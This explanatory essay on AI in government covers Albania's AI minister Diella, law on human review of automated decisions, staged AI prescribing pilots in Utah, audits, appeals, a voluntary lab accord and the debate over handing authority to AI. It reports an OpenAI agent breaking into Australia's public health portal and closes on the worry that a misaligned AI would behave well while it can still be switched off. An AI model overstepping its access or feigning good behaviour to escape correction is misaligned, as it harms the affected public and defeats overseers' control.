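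The dispute was possible because Lee posted the exchange, which let opponents ask the same system a different question and show how much the framing mattered. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, contrasts this with President Donald Trump, who told reporters in September that he used AI but declined to say how. Lee faced a week of jokes after his disclosure, while Trump's critics had nothing to examine. If disclosure is voluntary, leaders will probably learn to follow Trump's example.

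A leader can also disclose selectively, by posting the one helpful answer out of ten. To set an example, Bryson included the prompt and the name of the system when she put an AI-generated image on a slide. Leaders who cite AI in public could do the same and publish the whole exchange. Bryson notes that the sources a chatbot lists may not be the ones behind its output, but readers can check whether they support the claim.

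Governments would do well to save every official exchange a leader has with an AI system, including the system's name and version, and let an independent body decide when to release it. Requiring immediate publication would be a mistake, because a prime minister who knew that newspapers would print her prompts the next day might stop asking whether her policy was failing, which is one of the best uses of a private adviser. Britain's freedom of information law already allows some disclosure. In March 2025 *New Scientist* used it to obtain ChatGPT records from Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The records were a little embarrassing, but they showed him using the chatbot for background information and publicity advice, at least in those exchanges.

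Bryson also recommends asking several independent models, preferably from different countries. This should help with a single supplier's slant, but it protects less against mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. So agreement among the best systems may become less reassuring as they improve. All of them will also receive the same loaded question unless someone rewrites it, so the prime minister might learn more by letting the minister most opposed to closing schools write a second prompt. If she consults five systems, the record should include all five answers, because otherwise she can pick the one she wants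 and leave out the rest.

### A minister that nobody can question

Albania's government went beyond seeking advice from AI and gave an AI system a seat in the Cabinet. The system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped citizens use online government services. Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a minister on September 11, 2025. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes his promise that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". According to *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), the law firm Akin Gump's summary of the announcement, Diella would assess each bid independently and objectively.

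The reasoning behind the appointment is that the European Union, which Albania wants to join, has pressed it to fight corruption, and software that scores bids can't take bribes. But honest scoring protects only one stage of a tender. Suppose three companies want a contract, and criminals frighten two of them into withdrawing. If the remaining bid meets the requirements, even an evaluator who can't be bribed will award the contract to the company the criminals chose. An official can get a similar result by writing requirements that only one company can meet.

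There is little evidence that Diella has had the powers Rama described. In February 2026 Shehu reported that it was still technically a chatbot, and an IT expert told her there was no public evidence that it made decisions autonomously. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that in August the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, although it said the system's decisions would be auditable. On November 10 Rama said in Paris that he aimed to have procurement done entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje*.

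A week later he presented a new model of centralized procurement. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) describes AI's role as analyzing risk, and Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) describes Diella's role as helping businesses. Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second assistant, "Gjoni", is due to join Diella. These are more modest jobs than judging every bid. Risk analysis may also be more useful against the trick with the three companies, since software can detect that a company's rivals keep withdrawing.

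The appointment raised constitutional objections from the start. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible to sit in parliament, which only adult citizens are. Ministers also have to answer deputies' questions. Rama played a video of Diella addressing parliament with a scripted argument that the constitution mentions duties and accountability, but not flesh and blood. Opposition members banged on their desks. 82 Socialist members approved the new government without the usual debate, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* reported that judges were due to decide on June 2, 2026, whether Diella was compatible with the constitution. Rama was still assigning it work in November.

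The script's argument fails on accountability. An avatar can recite an answer, but it cannot be shamed, dismissed in any way that matters to it, or prosecuted. In practice, Rama answers for Diella, because a presidential decree made him responsible for creating and running it. This avoids a responsibility gap, and parliament knows whom to question. But the Cabinet has one fewer person who might contradict the prime minister, resign or later give evidence against him. In October 2025 Rama also announced 83 AI assistants connected to Diella, one for each Socialist member of parliament. If the assistants are ever seriously used, members who are supposed to question the government will be taking advice from the government's own system.

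That system belongs to the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which reports directly to Rama (Anliker, Neue Zürcher Zeitung). In December 2025 a court placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. Prosecutors suspected them of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated public contracts (Tirana Times, 2025). Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) says the investigation covers 19 procurement procedures worth up to about €59 million. Prosecutors allege that the group chose winners in advance and used threats and violence to make competitors drop their complaints. Police arrested the last fugitive in the case, the businessman Ergys Agasi, in August 2026. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews.

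The case shows why an incorruptible minister is only as trustworthy as the people who maintain it, although it doesn't show that anyone tampered with Diella. Its maintainers choose its data and instructions, and they could tell it to overlook certain companies. A *New York Times* report relayed by Alfapress raises this possibility but also quotes a scholar, Dr. Hoxhaj, who notes that the government has not interfered with the investigation. Rama said at the United Nations in September 2026 that he had created Diella partly to make the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), but human prosecutors have so far done more than Diella to achieve this.

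Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the government used for Diella, has sued for €1 million, saying she agreed to their use only for the original chatbot. Her lawsuit names the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a private company and Rama as defendants, but not Diella. The government denies wrongdoing.

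## Laws and institutions that keep a person answerable

Albania's parliament knows whom to question about Diella because a decree makes Rama responsible for it. Most government AI systems have no such decree, so general laws determine whether a person must take part in a decision, what that person must be able to do, and who is liable if the decision is wrong.

### Human review in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as refusing them income support. An organization may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly agrees, or if a law authorizes it. In the first two cases, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their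 side and contest the decision. Public agencies mostly rely on a law, which must include its own safeguards, so protections for claimants differ between countries.

The agency has to provide the human reviewer, and Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any signature counted as human involvement, an agency could avoid the article by paying caseworkers to approve refusals unread. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance from 2018. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Giving a caseworker full authority but only 15 seconds per file would not meet that standard.

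In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way around the article. A German lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a company that estimates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA would explain its scoring only in general terms, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would have to give an explanation that only SCHUFA could provide.

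Under the ruling, a contractor that sells fraud scores to an agency may have duties of its own under Article 22 if its score nearly always determines the outcome of a claim, even though a caseworker signs the letter. It is still unclear how heavily an official must rely on a score before those duties apply. A low override rate is a poor guide to that reliance, as the radiologists' records suggested, although courts may be tempted to use it.

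Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals more with how a system is designed than with individual decisions. It covers "high-risk" AI, including systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. The supplier must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output), disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under a separate article, the agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

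An agency could formally meet much of the act's oversight requirements with a training slide about automation bias and a stop button that staff are afraid to use because nobody is left to decide claims by hand. The act requires oversight to be effective but doesn't specify what share of errors the overseers must catch.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, postponed them. They will now apply to high-risk systems such as benefits software from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. Companies that breach them can then be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Each country decides whether its own public authorities can be fined.

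### Britain and the United States

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and replaced most of it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organizations have been free to automate most significant decisions, provided they tell the person, let them comment on the result and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which will include many disability claims. In practice, the change moves human review from before the decision to after it, and the claimant has to request the review.

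The new act treats a decision as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", which is a better test than whether a person signed it. But ministers, whose own departments use these systems, can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, with Parliament's approval. Compliance would also be in name only if the official handling a request only reread the system's output and confirmed it.

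The United States has no general statute that gives people a right to human review of automated decisions, but the Constitution gives some of them a related right. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments, and that an impartial official must decide the case on the evidence presented there. An official who felt bound to follow an automated system's score would not satisfy that requirement.

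The Office of Management and Budget also issued a memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it, train its operators, and give the people affected timely human review and a chance to appeal when appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by explaining in writing why it would do more harm than good or seriously impede the agency's work.

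An agency can avoid most of these duties by declaring that its score is not a principal basis for the decision, much as SCHUFA did. A claimant usually cannot sue to enforce a memorandum, and any president can withdraw it.

Some states have put similar duties into statutes. Spatola lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among those building rules for public-sector AI around inventories, impact assessments and human review. Montana's 2025 law requires a person in a responsible position to review certain AI decisions and recommendations. Spatola worries that such laws check only whether a person can intervene. He proposes that agencies test whether reviewers still detect failures after months of using a system and can realistically override it under time pressure. None of the laws described here makes that test a condition for using AI.

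### A named owner

Because a caseworker can answer only for individual files, someone more senior has to answer for the system. If the agency names that person in advance, a forum doesn't have to work out later who was in charge. The forum can then ask her why the agency chose the system, judge whether she took reasonable care, and impose consequences on someone who had the power to prevent the harm.

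Since 2016, British banks have had to name a senior manager for each major area of their business, and regulators can penalize managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. Five years later, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank properly checked whether its supplier was ready. The regulator did not have to show that he could have found the software faults himself. A similar rule could work for AI that no official can match, since a director can be expected to demand good tests of a system without being able to do its job.

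An owner who lacks a budget, test results or the authority to switch the system off is still a moral crumple zone, blamed for a system she has little control over. Owners can also leave before anyone disciplines them, as the two department heads did in the Robodebt case. And an owner can't answer for systems she doesn't know about. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on or around AI in British public services. Some described council staff "secretly" pasting case notes into ChatGPT, and one said council traffic to the site came from more than a thousand users a month. Others said councils had to rely on suppliers when they wanted something changed. A council's named owner might therefore have little control even over software the council bought officially.

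An experiment on AI agents gives some indirect support for making one person responsible. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of agents acted less safely than a single agent, largely because responsibility was spread among them. A single agent scored 24 percentage points higher on safety than an ordinary team. Designating one member as the safety lead raised the team's score by 26 points, enough to close the gap. Designating a lead and adding a safety document together raised it by 32 points.

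Most of the improvement came from whether the teams tested their work, discovered a harm and fixed it. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs that were alike in all three respects, the benefit of having a lead fell to about 6 points.

People are also less likely to act when they think someone else might. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

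The resemblance makes it plausible that naming a lead would also help a human team. The AI lead had no career to lose, so fear of punishment can't explain its effect. Just giving someone the job may therefore help somewhat even where sanctions are weak. But a human lead may hide bad news to protect herself, her colleagues may stop checking because safety is now her job, and her boss can overrule her. The experiment is better evidence for assigning someone to check a project than for making a director answer to parliament, and an agency would still need to test the assignment with its own staff.

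### Authority in stages

An agency can also limit how much a system decides until its performance justifies more authority. Utah is doing this with medical prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can waive some state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product, if the industry's regulator agrees. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor.

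ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterward each day. In the last stage, a physician reviews a sample each week. The system can choose only among preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne.

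The arrangement begins with a human in the loop and gradually moves the physician further from the individual patient. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinical system normally has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it before it can advance. Companies report to the office every month, and the office verifies the key figures and can end a pilot at any time.

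How much can these reviews detect? If a share *p* of prescriptions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* prescriptions contains at least one wrong one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to each stage, assuming a weekly sample of 50.

| Prescriptions reviewed | 4% are wrong | 1% are wrong | 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 98% | 63% | 10% |
| Second stage's 500 | over 99% | 99% | 39% |
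| One weekly sample of 50 | 87% | 39% | 5% |
| Forty weekly samples (2,000) | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

The first stage would almost certainly expose a poor system, but it can't show that a system is excellent. If physicians found nothing wrong with 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent. After 500 clean prescriptions, it could be 0.6 percent. (Both are the upper limits of a 95 percent confidence range.)

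These figures are correct only if the physician recognizes every error she sees. If she catches only 40 percent of them, as in the earlier benefits example, her chance of finding an error in one weekly sample at a 1 percent error rate falls from 39 to 18 percent.

Weekly samples are also slow to show that the system has gotten worse. If an update doubled the error rate from 1 to 2 percent, physicians would need to review about 900 prescriptions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change while keeping the risk of a false alarm below 5 percent. At 50 a week, that would take about four months, or a third of the pilot. After an update, the system should therefore return to an earlier stage, at least briefly.

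Random samples are particularly bad at finding errors that fall on a small group. If 2 percent of patients have rosacea, which can look like acne, and the system gets half of them wrong, the overall error rate is 1 percent, but a weekly sample of 50 includes only one such patient on average. If physicians instead picked 50 patients with signs of rosacea, they would probably see the problem in the first week. An agency needs random samples to estimate the overall error rate and targeted ones to look for failures it has reason to suspect.

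Utah has corrected a sampling problem of this kind. An earlier pilot lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Full review could originally end after 250 prescriptions in total, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 for each group of medications. With ten groups of equal size, the old rule would have covered only 25 prescriptions from each. At a 1 percent error rate, the chance of seeing an error in a particular group would have been 22 percent, compared with 92 percent under the new rule. After full review ends, physicians check a random sample of about 10 percent, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, so they never see about nine in ten later errors.

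Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations in real cases. Automation bias can also produce agreement, so a high rate doesn't prove that the recommendations were correct. In a small sample, a weak system can also pass by chance. If the target were 95 percent agreement among 100 patients, a system with a long-run rate of 93 percent would pass about 29 percent of the time.

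The pilot does well at keeping somebody answerable. A licensed physician is the prescriber of record for every prescription, and companies must carry insurance or insure themselves and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Nolla's contract with the state, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), preserves the legal remedies of anyone the product physically harms. But by the third stage, the physician's name will be on many prescriptions she has never seen. She can fairly answer for the protocol and the weekly reviews. If a licensing board also blamed her for each prescription, she would become a crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions the system made without her.

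The office that supervises the pilots must also foster innovation. When the state's medical licensing board challenged the Doctronic pilot, the office declined to suspend it, saying that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care", as the law firm Hooper Lundy reports. In its letter to the board, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the office described its task as testing AI safely in a controlled environment. It may have been right about Doctronic, but a body that wants a pilot to succeed is a poor choice to make the final decision on stopping it. Federal law may also apply. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that Utah cannot waive federal law, under which Nolla's system might count as a medical device that needs approval.

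Staging suits acne creams because most mistakes with them are minor and reversible. A benefits agency could do the same by first letting a system approve claims on its own, since a mistaken approval costs money but leaves nobody without an income. The agency could then require much stronger evidence before letting the system refuse a claim.

### Audits and incident records

An outcome audit checks whether decisions were right, regardless of the procedure followed. The American food assistance program, SNAP, has run one for decades. Each month, every state recalculates what households in a random sample of cases should have received, and federal reviewers recheck some of those cases. The national payment error rate for 2024 was 10.9 percent. Starting in late 2027, a law passed in 2025 will require states with high error rates to pay part of the cost of benefits. The audit gives overseers a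 number by which to judge states, and the law attaches consequences to it, but the audit can't explain the decision in any single family's case.

In the 2010s, federal investigators found that several states had used a consultant's methods to hide errors in their audit samples, and the government published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016. Some states later paid millions of dollars in settlements. An audit with serious consequences gives people a reason to falsify it, so the agency being audited should not choose the sample or do the first review.

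The payment error rate also covers only households that receive benefits. Reviewers measure wrongful refusals separately, and states face no comparable penalty for them. A state that bought AI to reduce its error rate would therefore have little financial reason to check whether the system turned away eligible people.

Incident records work on a smaller scale. They preserve what happened in particular cases so that someone can later see a pattern, but they depend on people being willing to report. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Waiving some penalties to get better explanations makes sense for honest mistakes, but not for a manager who ignored fifty reports.

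Records are less useful if the organization that caused an incident decides what to include. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes how one of OpenAI's agents broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, told the government on September 10 through a public mailbox, and days later left the case off a list of incidents it published. Agencies can also delete records too soon. The EU's AI Act will require them to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but it took years for courts to hear the main cases about Robodebt and Horizon.

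Gaube and colleagues recommend a separate layer of "compliance oversight", in which officers use such information to enforce legal and contractual duties, for instance by ordering a supplier to retrain a model. Without these officers, an agency can collect incident reports for years and never act on them.

### Appeals and liability

An appeal is the only one of these arrangements that lets the warehouse worker himself challenge the decision. He can ask about his own payslips, and the official hearing the appeal can reverse the refusal. This works only if that official did not make the original decision, can see the facts behind it, and is free to disagree with the system.

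Few people appeal, however. In 2023, private insurers that run plans under Medicare, the American health program for older people, refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment. The health research group KFF found that patients or doctors appealed 11.7 percent of those refusals, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of those appealed. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the error rate may be lower among the refusals nobody appealed. But even if only one in ten of those was wrong, about 280,000 errors went unchallenged.

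Appeals also fail when each success changes only the case that was appealed, as happened with Robodebt. An agency could prevent this by committing in advance to reopen every similar refusal after a set number of successful appeals, such as ten about projected income, and to report the result to an outside auditor.

Liability gives an institution a financial reason to fix its system before people complain. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to Jake Moffatt, who had relied on its chatbot's mistaken account of its bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

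Someone misled by a government chatbot might be unable to recover their losses. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked a Navy employee how much he could earn without losing it. The employee gave him an outdated answer, and Richmond lost six months of payments. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled that he could not recover the money, because officials cannot spend public funds without authorization from Congress, whatever advice they gave. American law also bars most damages claims against the federal government for misrepresentation. If a federal agency replaced its advisers with a chatbot, the people who believed its wrong answers would still bear most of the losses.

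Legislatures can require an agency that uses an AI system to compensate people for specified losses the system causes, without proof of fault. Taxpayers would pay, but the money could come out of the budget of the program that used the system, so that its managers would notice. The agency would also have a reason to demand better terms from its supplier. The main risks are that managers would settle quietly to avoid publicity, leaving the public without an explanation, or would stop using a system that makes fewer mistakes than their staff, because the agency would owe this compensation only for the system's mistakes.

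### Auditors that companies hire

An agency controls its own procedures but has much less control over the general-purpose models that its suppliers build on. In the United States, the main new arrangement for checking those models, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. President Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed it on September 29, 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

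The companies agreed on dates in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they will hire their auditors by December 31 and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

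The accord provides for explanation and some judgment, but the forum is part of the company being held accountable. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose sanctions. Trump called the accord morally binding. He also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Görgen notes that Trump has not defined the board's membership or powers.

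Auditors have an incentive to please a company that hires them and can replace them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after its accounts were found to be badly misleading. Congress responded by creating a board that inspects the auditors of public companies and can fine them. The board's staff still found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023, but the public knows that figure because the law gave the board the power to inspect.

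Compulsory audits aren't enough either. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports. The law lets employers decide whether their tool influences hiring enough to be covered, so outsiders can't tell whether the other 373 were breaking it.

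The accord's advantage is speed. Its signatories set deadlines within about two months, while the EU has postponed duties it adopted in 2024. The accord also leaves open whether its measures will become law. Until then, a government agency could require access to the auditor's report as a condition of buying a model, which would give at least one outside body a right to read it.

### Citizens' assemblies

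Somebody has to choose the standards that auditors check systems against. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) propose giving ordinary citizens a role in this. Landemore is a Yale political scientist who has long argued for governing through randomly selected citizens, and Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. They focus on how fast companies and countries should develop the most powerful AI. Leaders of several companies have said development may be moving too fast, but each fears that slowing down would give a rival the lead.

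Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave to catch a hare. They argue that rivals would slow down together if each trusted the others to do the same. That trust requires verification and a witness every side finds credible. Evaluators whom the companies bring in and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang think a citizens' assembly could help if it represented humanity's diversity and was independent of both companies and governments.

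The argument depends on how the rivals value each outcome. Suppose slowing down together is worth 4 to each side, racing while the other slows is worth 3, both racing is worth 2, and slowing alone is worth nothing. Each side should then slow down if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too, and a trusted witness could supply that confidence. But if racing alone is worth 5, because the winner gains a lasting military advantage, racing is better however much each side trusts the other. Landemore and Tang believe that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, but some governments may disagree.

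Another objection is that such assemblies aren't accountable to the public. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argued in 2020 that giving them the power to decide would require everyone else to defer blindly to a small group they did not choose. Members are selected by lottery and go home afterward, so voters can't remove them. Organizers can also influence the result by setting the question and choosing the experts, just as an aide who writes a prompt can influence a chatbot's advice.

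Ireland avoided much of this problem by letting voters decide. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended relaxing the country's abortion ban, a parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and a referendum in 2018 approved the change with 66 percent of the vote. Without a commitment to a public vote, a government can set aside an assembly's advice. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "unfiltered", but the government then weakened or dropped many of them. The members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. A world assembly would be weaker still, because there is no world electorate to confirm its advice and no government with a duty to respond.

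A national assembly seems better suited to a narrower question, such as how many eligible people a benefits system may wrongly refuse to prevent one wrongful payment. Its members could hear from claimants, fraud investigators and auditors and then recommend a ratio, without needing to understand the software. The minister would have to accept the ratio or tell parliament why not.

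## Whether people should hand authority to AI that decides better

A minister can still reject a citizens' assembly's recommendation. If AI made better decisions than ministers, people would have to ask whether any person should keep that final say. Handover means deliberately giving the final say to AI. Writers and AI executives began arguing about handover in public in the fall of 2026.

### The case for handover

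Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the idea in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, explains that Alexander separates it from "successionism", the view that AI should succeed people as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Supporters of handover put human interests first, but think that AI with the right aims might serve those interests best if it were in control. Their argument runs roughly like this:

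1. Governments exist to serve people.
2. AI will become better at serving people than human officials are.
3. Keeping human officials in charge will then cause harm that people could have avoided.
4. People should therefore hand authority to AI.

Leaving decisions to staff could cause a lot of harm. In the benefits example, caseworkers wrongly refuse 6 percent of eligible claimants and the system wrongly refuses 2 percent. In an agency with 100,000 eligible claimants, caseworkers would wrongly refuse 4,000 more people than the system would.

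Supporters often compare government to driving. In *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) describes their argument that once statistics show driverless cars are safer, people should drive far less, if at all. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had.

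But nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and a passenger still chooses where to go, whereas much of politics consists of choosing which goals to pursue. Regulators can also take driverless cars off the road. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of the company Cruise within weeks of one of its cars dragging a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the city still had plenty of people who could drive.

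The argument's premises also support only using the AI's judgment, which ministers could do by taking its advice without giving up authority. Handing over authority improves results only where ministers would have rejected good advice. Suppose they overrule the AI in 100 of 1,000 decisions, and the AI is right in 73 of those 100, as the flood software was. Handover would then add 46 correct decisions (73 − 27), a gain of 4.6 percentage points. A supporter could answer that the rejected advice will often concern the most important decisions, such as unpopular measures against an epidemic, and that some decisions come too fast for a minister to approve.

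According to Parekh, Alexander describes five forms of AI rule: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The names give some idea of how much authority the AI would have. Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of the order founded by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and removed elected governments that it thought had betrayed that order. So a Kemalist AI would presumably leave politics to people unless they crossed certain lines. A president holds one powerful office, while a parliament divides power among many members. Philosophers use "night watchman" for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud.

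Teslo (2026) writes in *Handing over humanity* that Alexander seems to favor the form he calls God. In the passage she quotes, he imagines that people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned, meaning it has the aims they want. He would then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

An objection to that form may not apply to the milder ones. Under a Night Watchman, for instance, elected governments might still set taxes and run schools. But the milder forms could be less stable than they look, because an AI strong enough to stop every army could also take over the schools if its aims changed.

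### Being right and being in charge

Danaher adapted to algorithms an argument that David Estlund made about rule by the knowledgeable. Estlund thinks it is a mistake to infer authority from expertise. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he calls this the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian who knows exactly what her neighbor should eat still has no right to throw out his food. By the same reasoning, even if AI governed better than any cabinet, that alone would not give people a duty to obey it.

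The best reply for supporters of handover comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. He argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. On that view, knowing better can give someone authority. But Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a spouse is one example. Supporters of handover would have to show that making a country's laws is not such a matter.

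Estlund accepts that some authority does not depend on actual consent. In one of his examples, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. The passenger cannot escape the duty by refusing to recognize her authority, because refusing would be wrong. Perhaps it would also be wrong to refuse to obey an AI that could prevent thousands of deaths. However, the attendant's authority covers a few tasks and ends with the emergency, while a government's covers nearly everything and has no natural end. Estlund also expects reasonable people to disagree about who the experts are, since any group that looks wiser may have biases nobody has identified. People could raise the same objection to an AI system trained by a single company.

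Voters are not obviously entitled to be in charge either. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to live under incompetent decisions, and that ignorant voters violate it. An eligible claimant refused by an agency never agreed to its 6 percent error rate. Defenders of democracy can answer that giving everyone an equal vote doesn't require anyone to accept that someone else is wiser. This explains why voters have a better claim to rule than a self-appointed expert, but the claimant still lacks the money for her rent.

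### Self-government and disagreement about what is better

A benevolent and competent AI with authority over people would resemble the good despot in John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), who manages everything for a passive people. Mill asked, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?" He expected them to lose interest in public affairs and then the ability to think about them, much as Vallor worries that caseworkers will lose moral skill. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes a different objection, that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the slave's comfort depends on the master's continued kindness.

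Supporters of handover can reply that most people govern very little now. One voter among 30 million almost never changes a result. If AI rule doubled her income and shortened her working week, she might have more control over her own life than she ever had through voting. But when many voters are angry about the same thing, they can remove a government together. Whether that power is worth several thousand wrongful refusals a year is a value judgment, and people who understand all the facts could disagree about it.

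People will also disagree about what counts as governing better. The best reply is that many failures of government aren't controversial. Hardly anyone wants bribed inspectors, lost files or a slow response to an epidemic. On the questions that are controversial, the AI could find out what people want and do that.

Knowing what people want does not always settle what to do, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the 18th century. Imagine three equal groups of voters who rank three uses of the same money:

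| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hospitals | Flood defenses | Tax cuts |
| B | Flood defenses | Tax cuts | Hospitals |
| C | Tax cuts | Hospitals | Flood defenses |

An AI might have to choose between hospitals, flood defenses and tax cuts for three equal groups of voters. Groups A and C prefer hospitals to flood defenses, A and B prefer flood defenses to tax cuts, and B and C prefer tax cuts to hospitals. Whatever the AI picks, two-thirds of voters would prefer a particular alternative, even if the AI has complete information about what everyone wants. It could weigh how strongly each group feels, but somebody has to decide how to compare one person's strong wish with several people's mild ones. Human governments have the same problem, and they settle it by voting under rules that voters can later change, which gives the losers a reason to accept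 the result for now.

### Checking an AI's aims and dismissing it

Alexander's proposal applies only once people are satisfied that the AI is aligned. Teslo doubts that they could ever establish this. Good behavior during a trial is limited evidence because people can still switch the system off, which gives a system with bad aims a reason to behave well until they no longer can. Even a perfect record might therefore not predict what it would do after a permanent handover.

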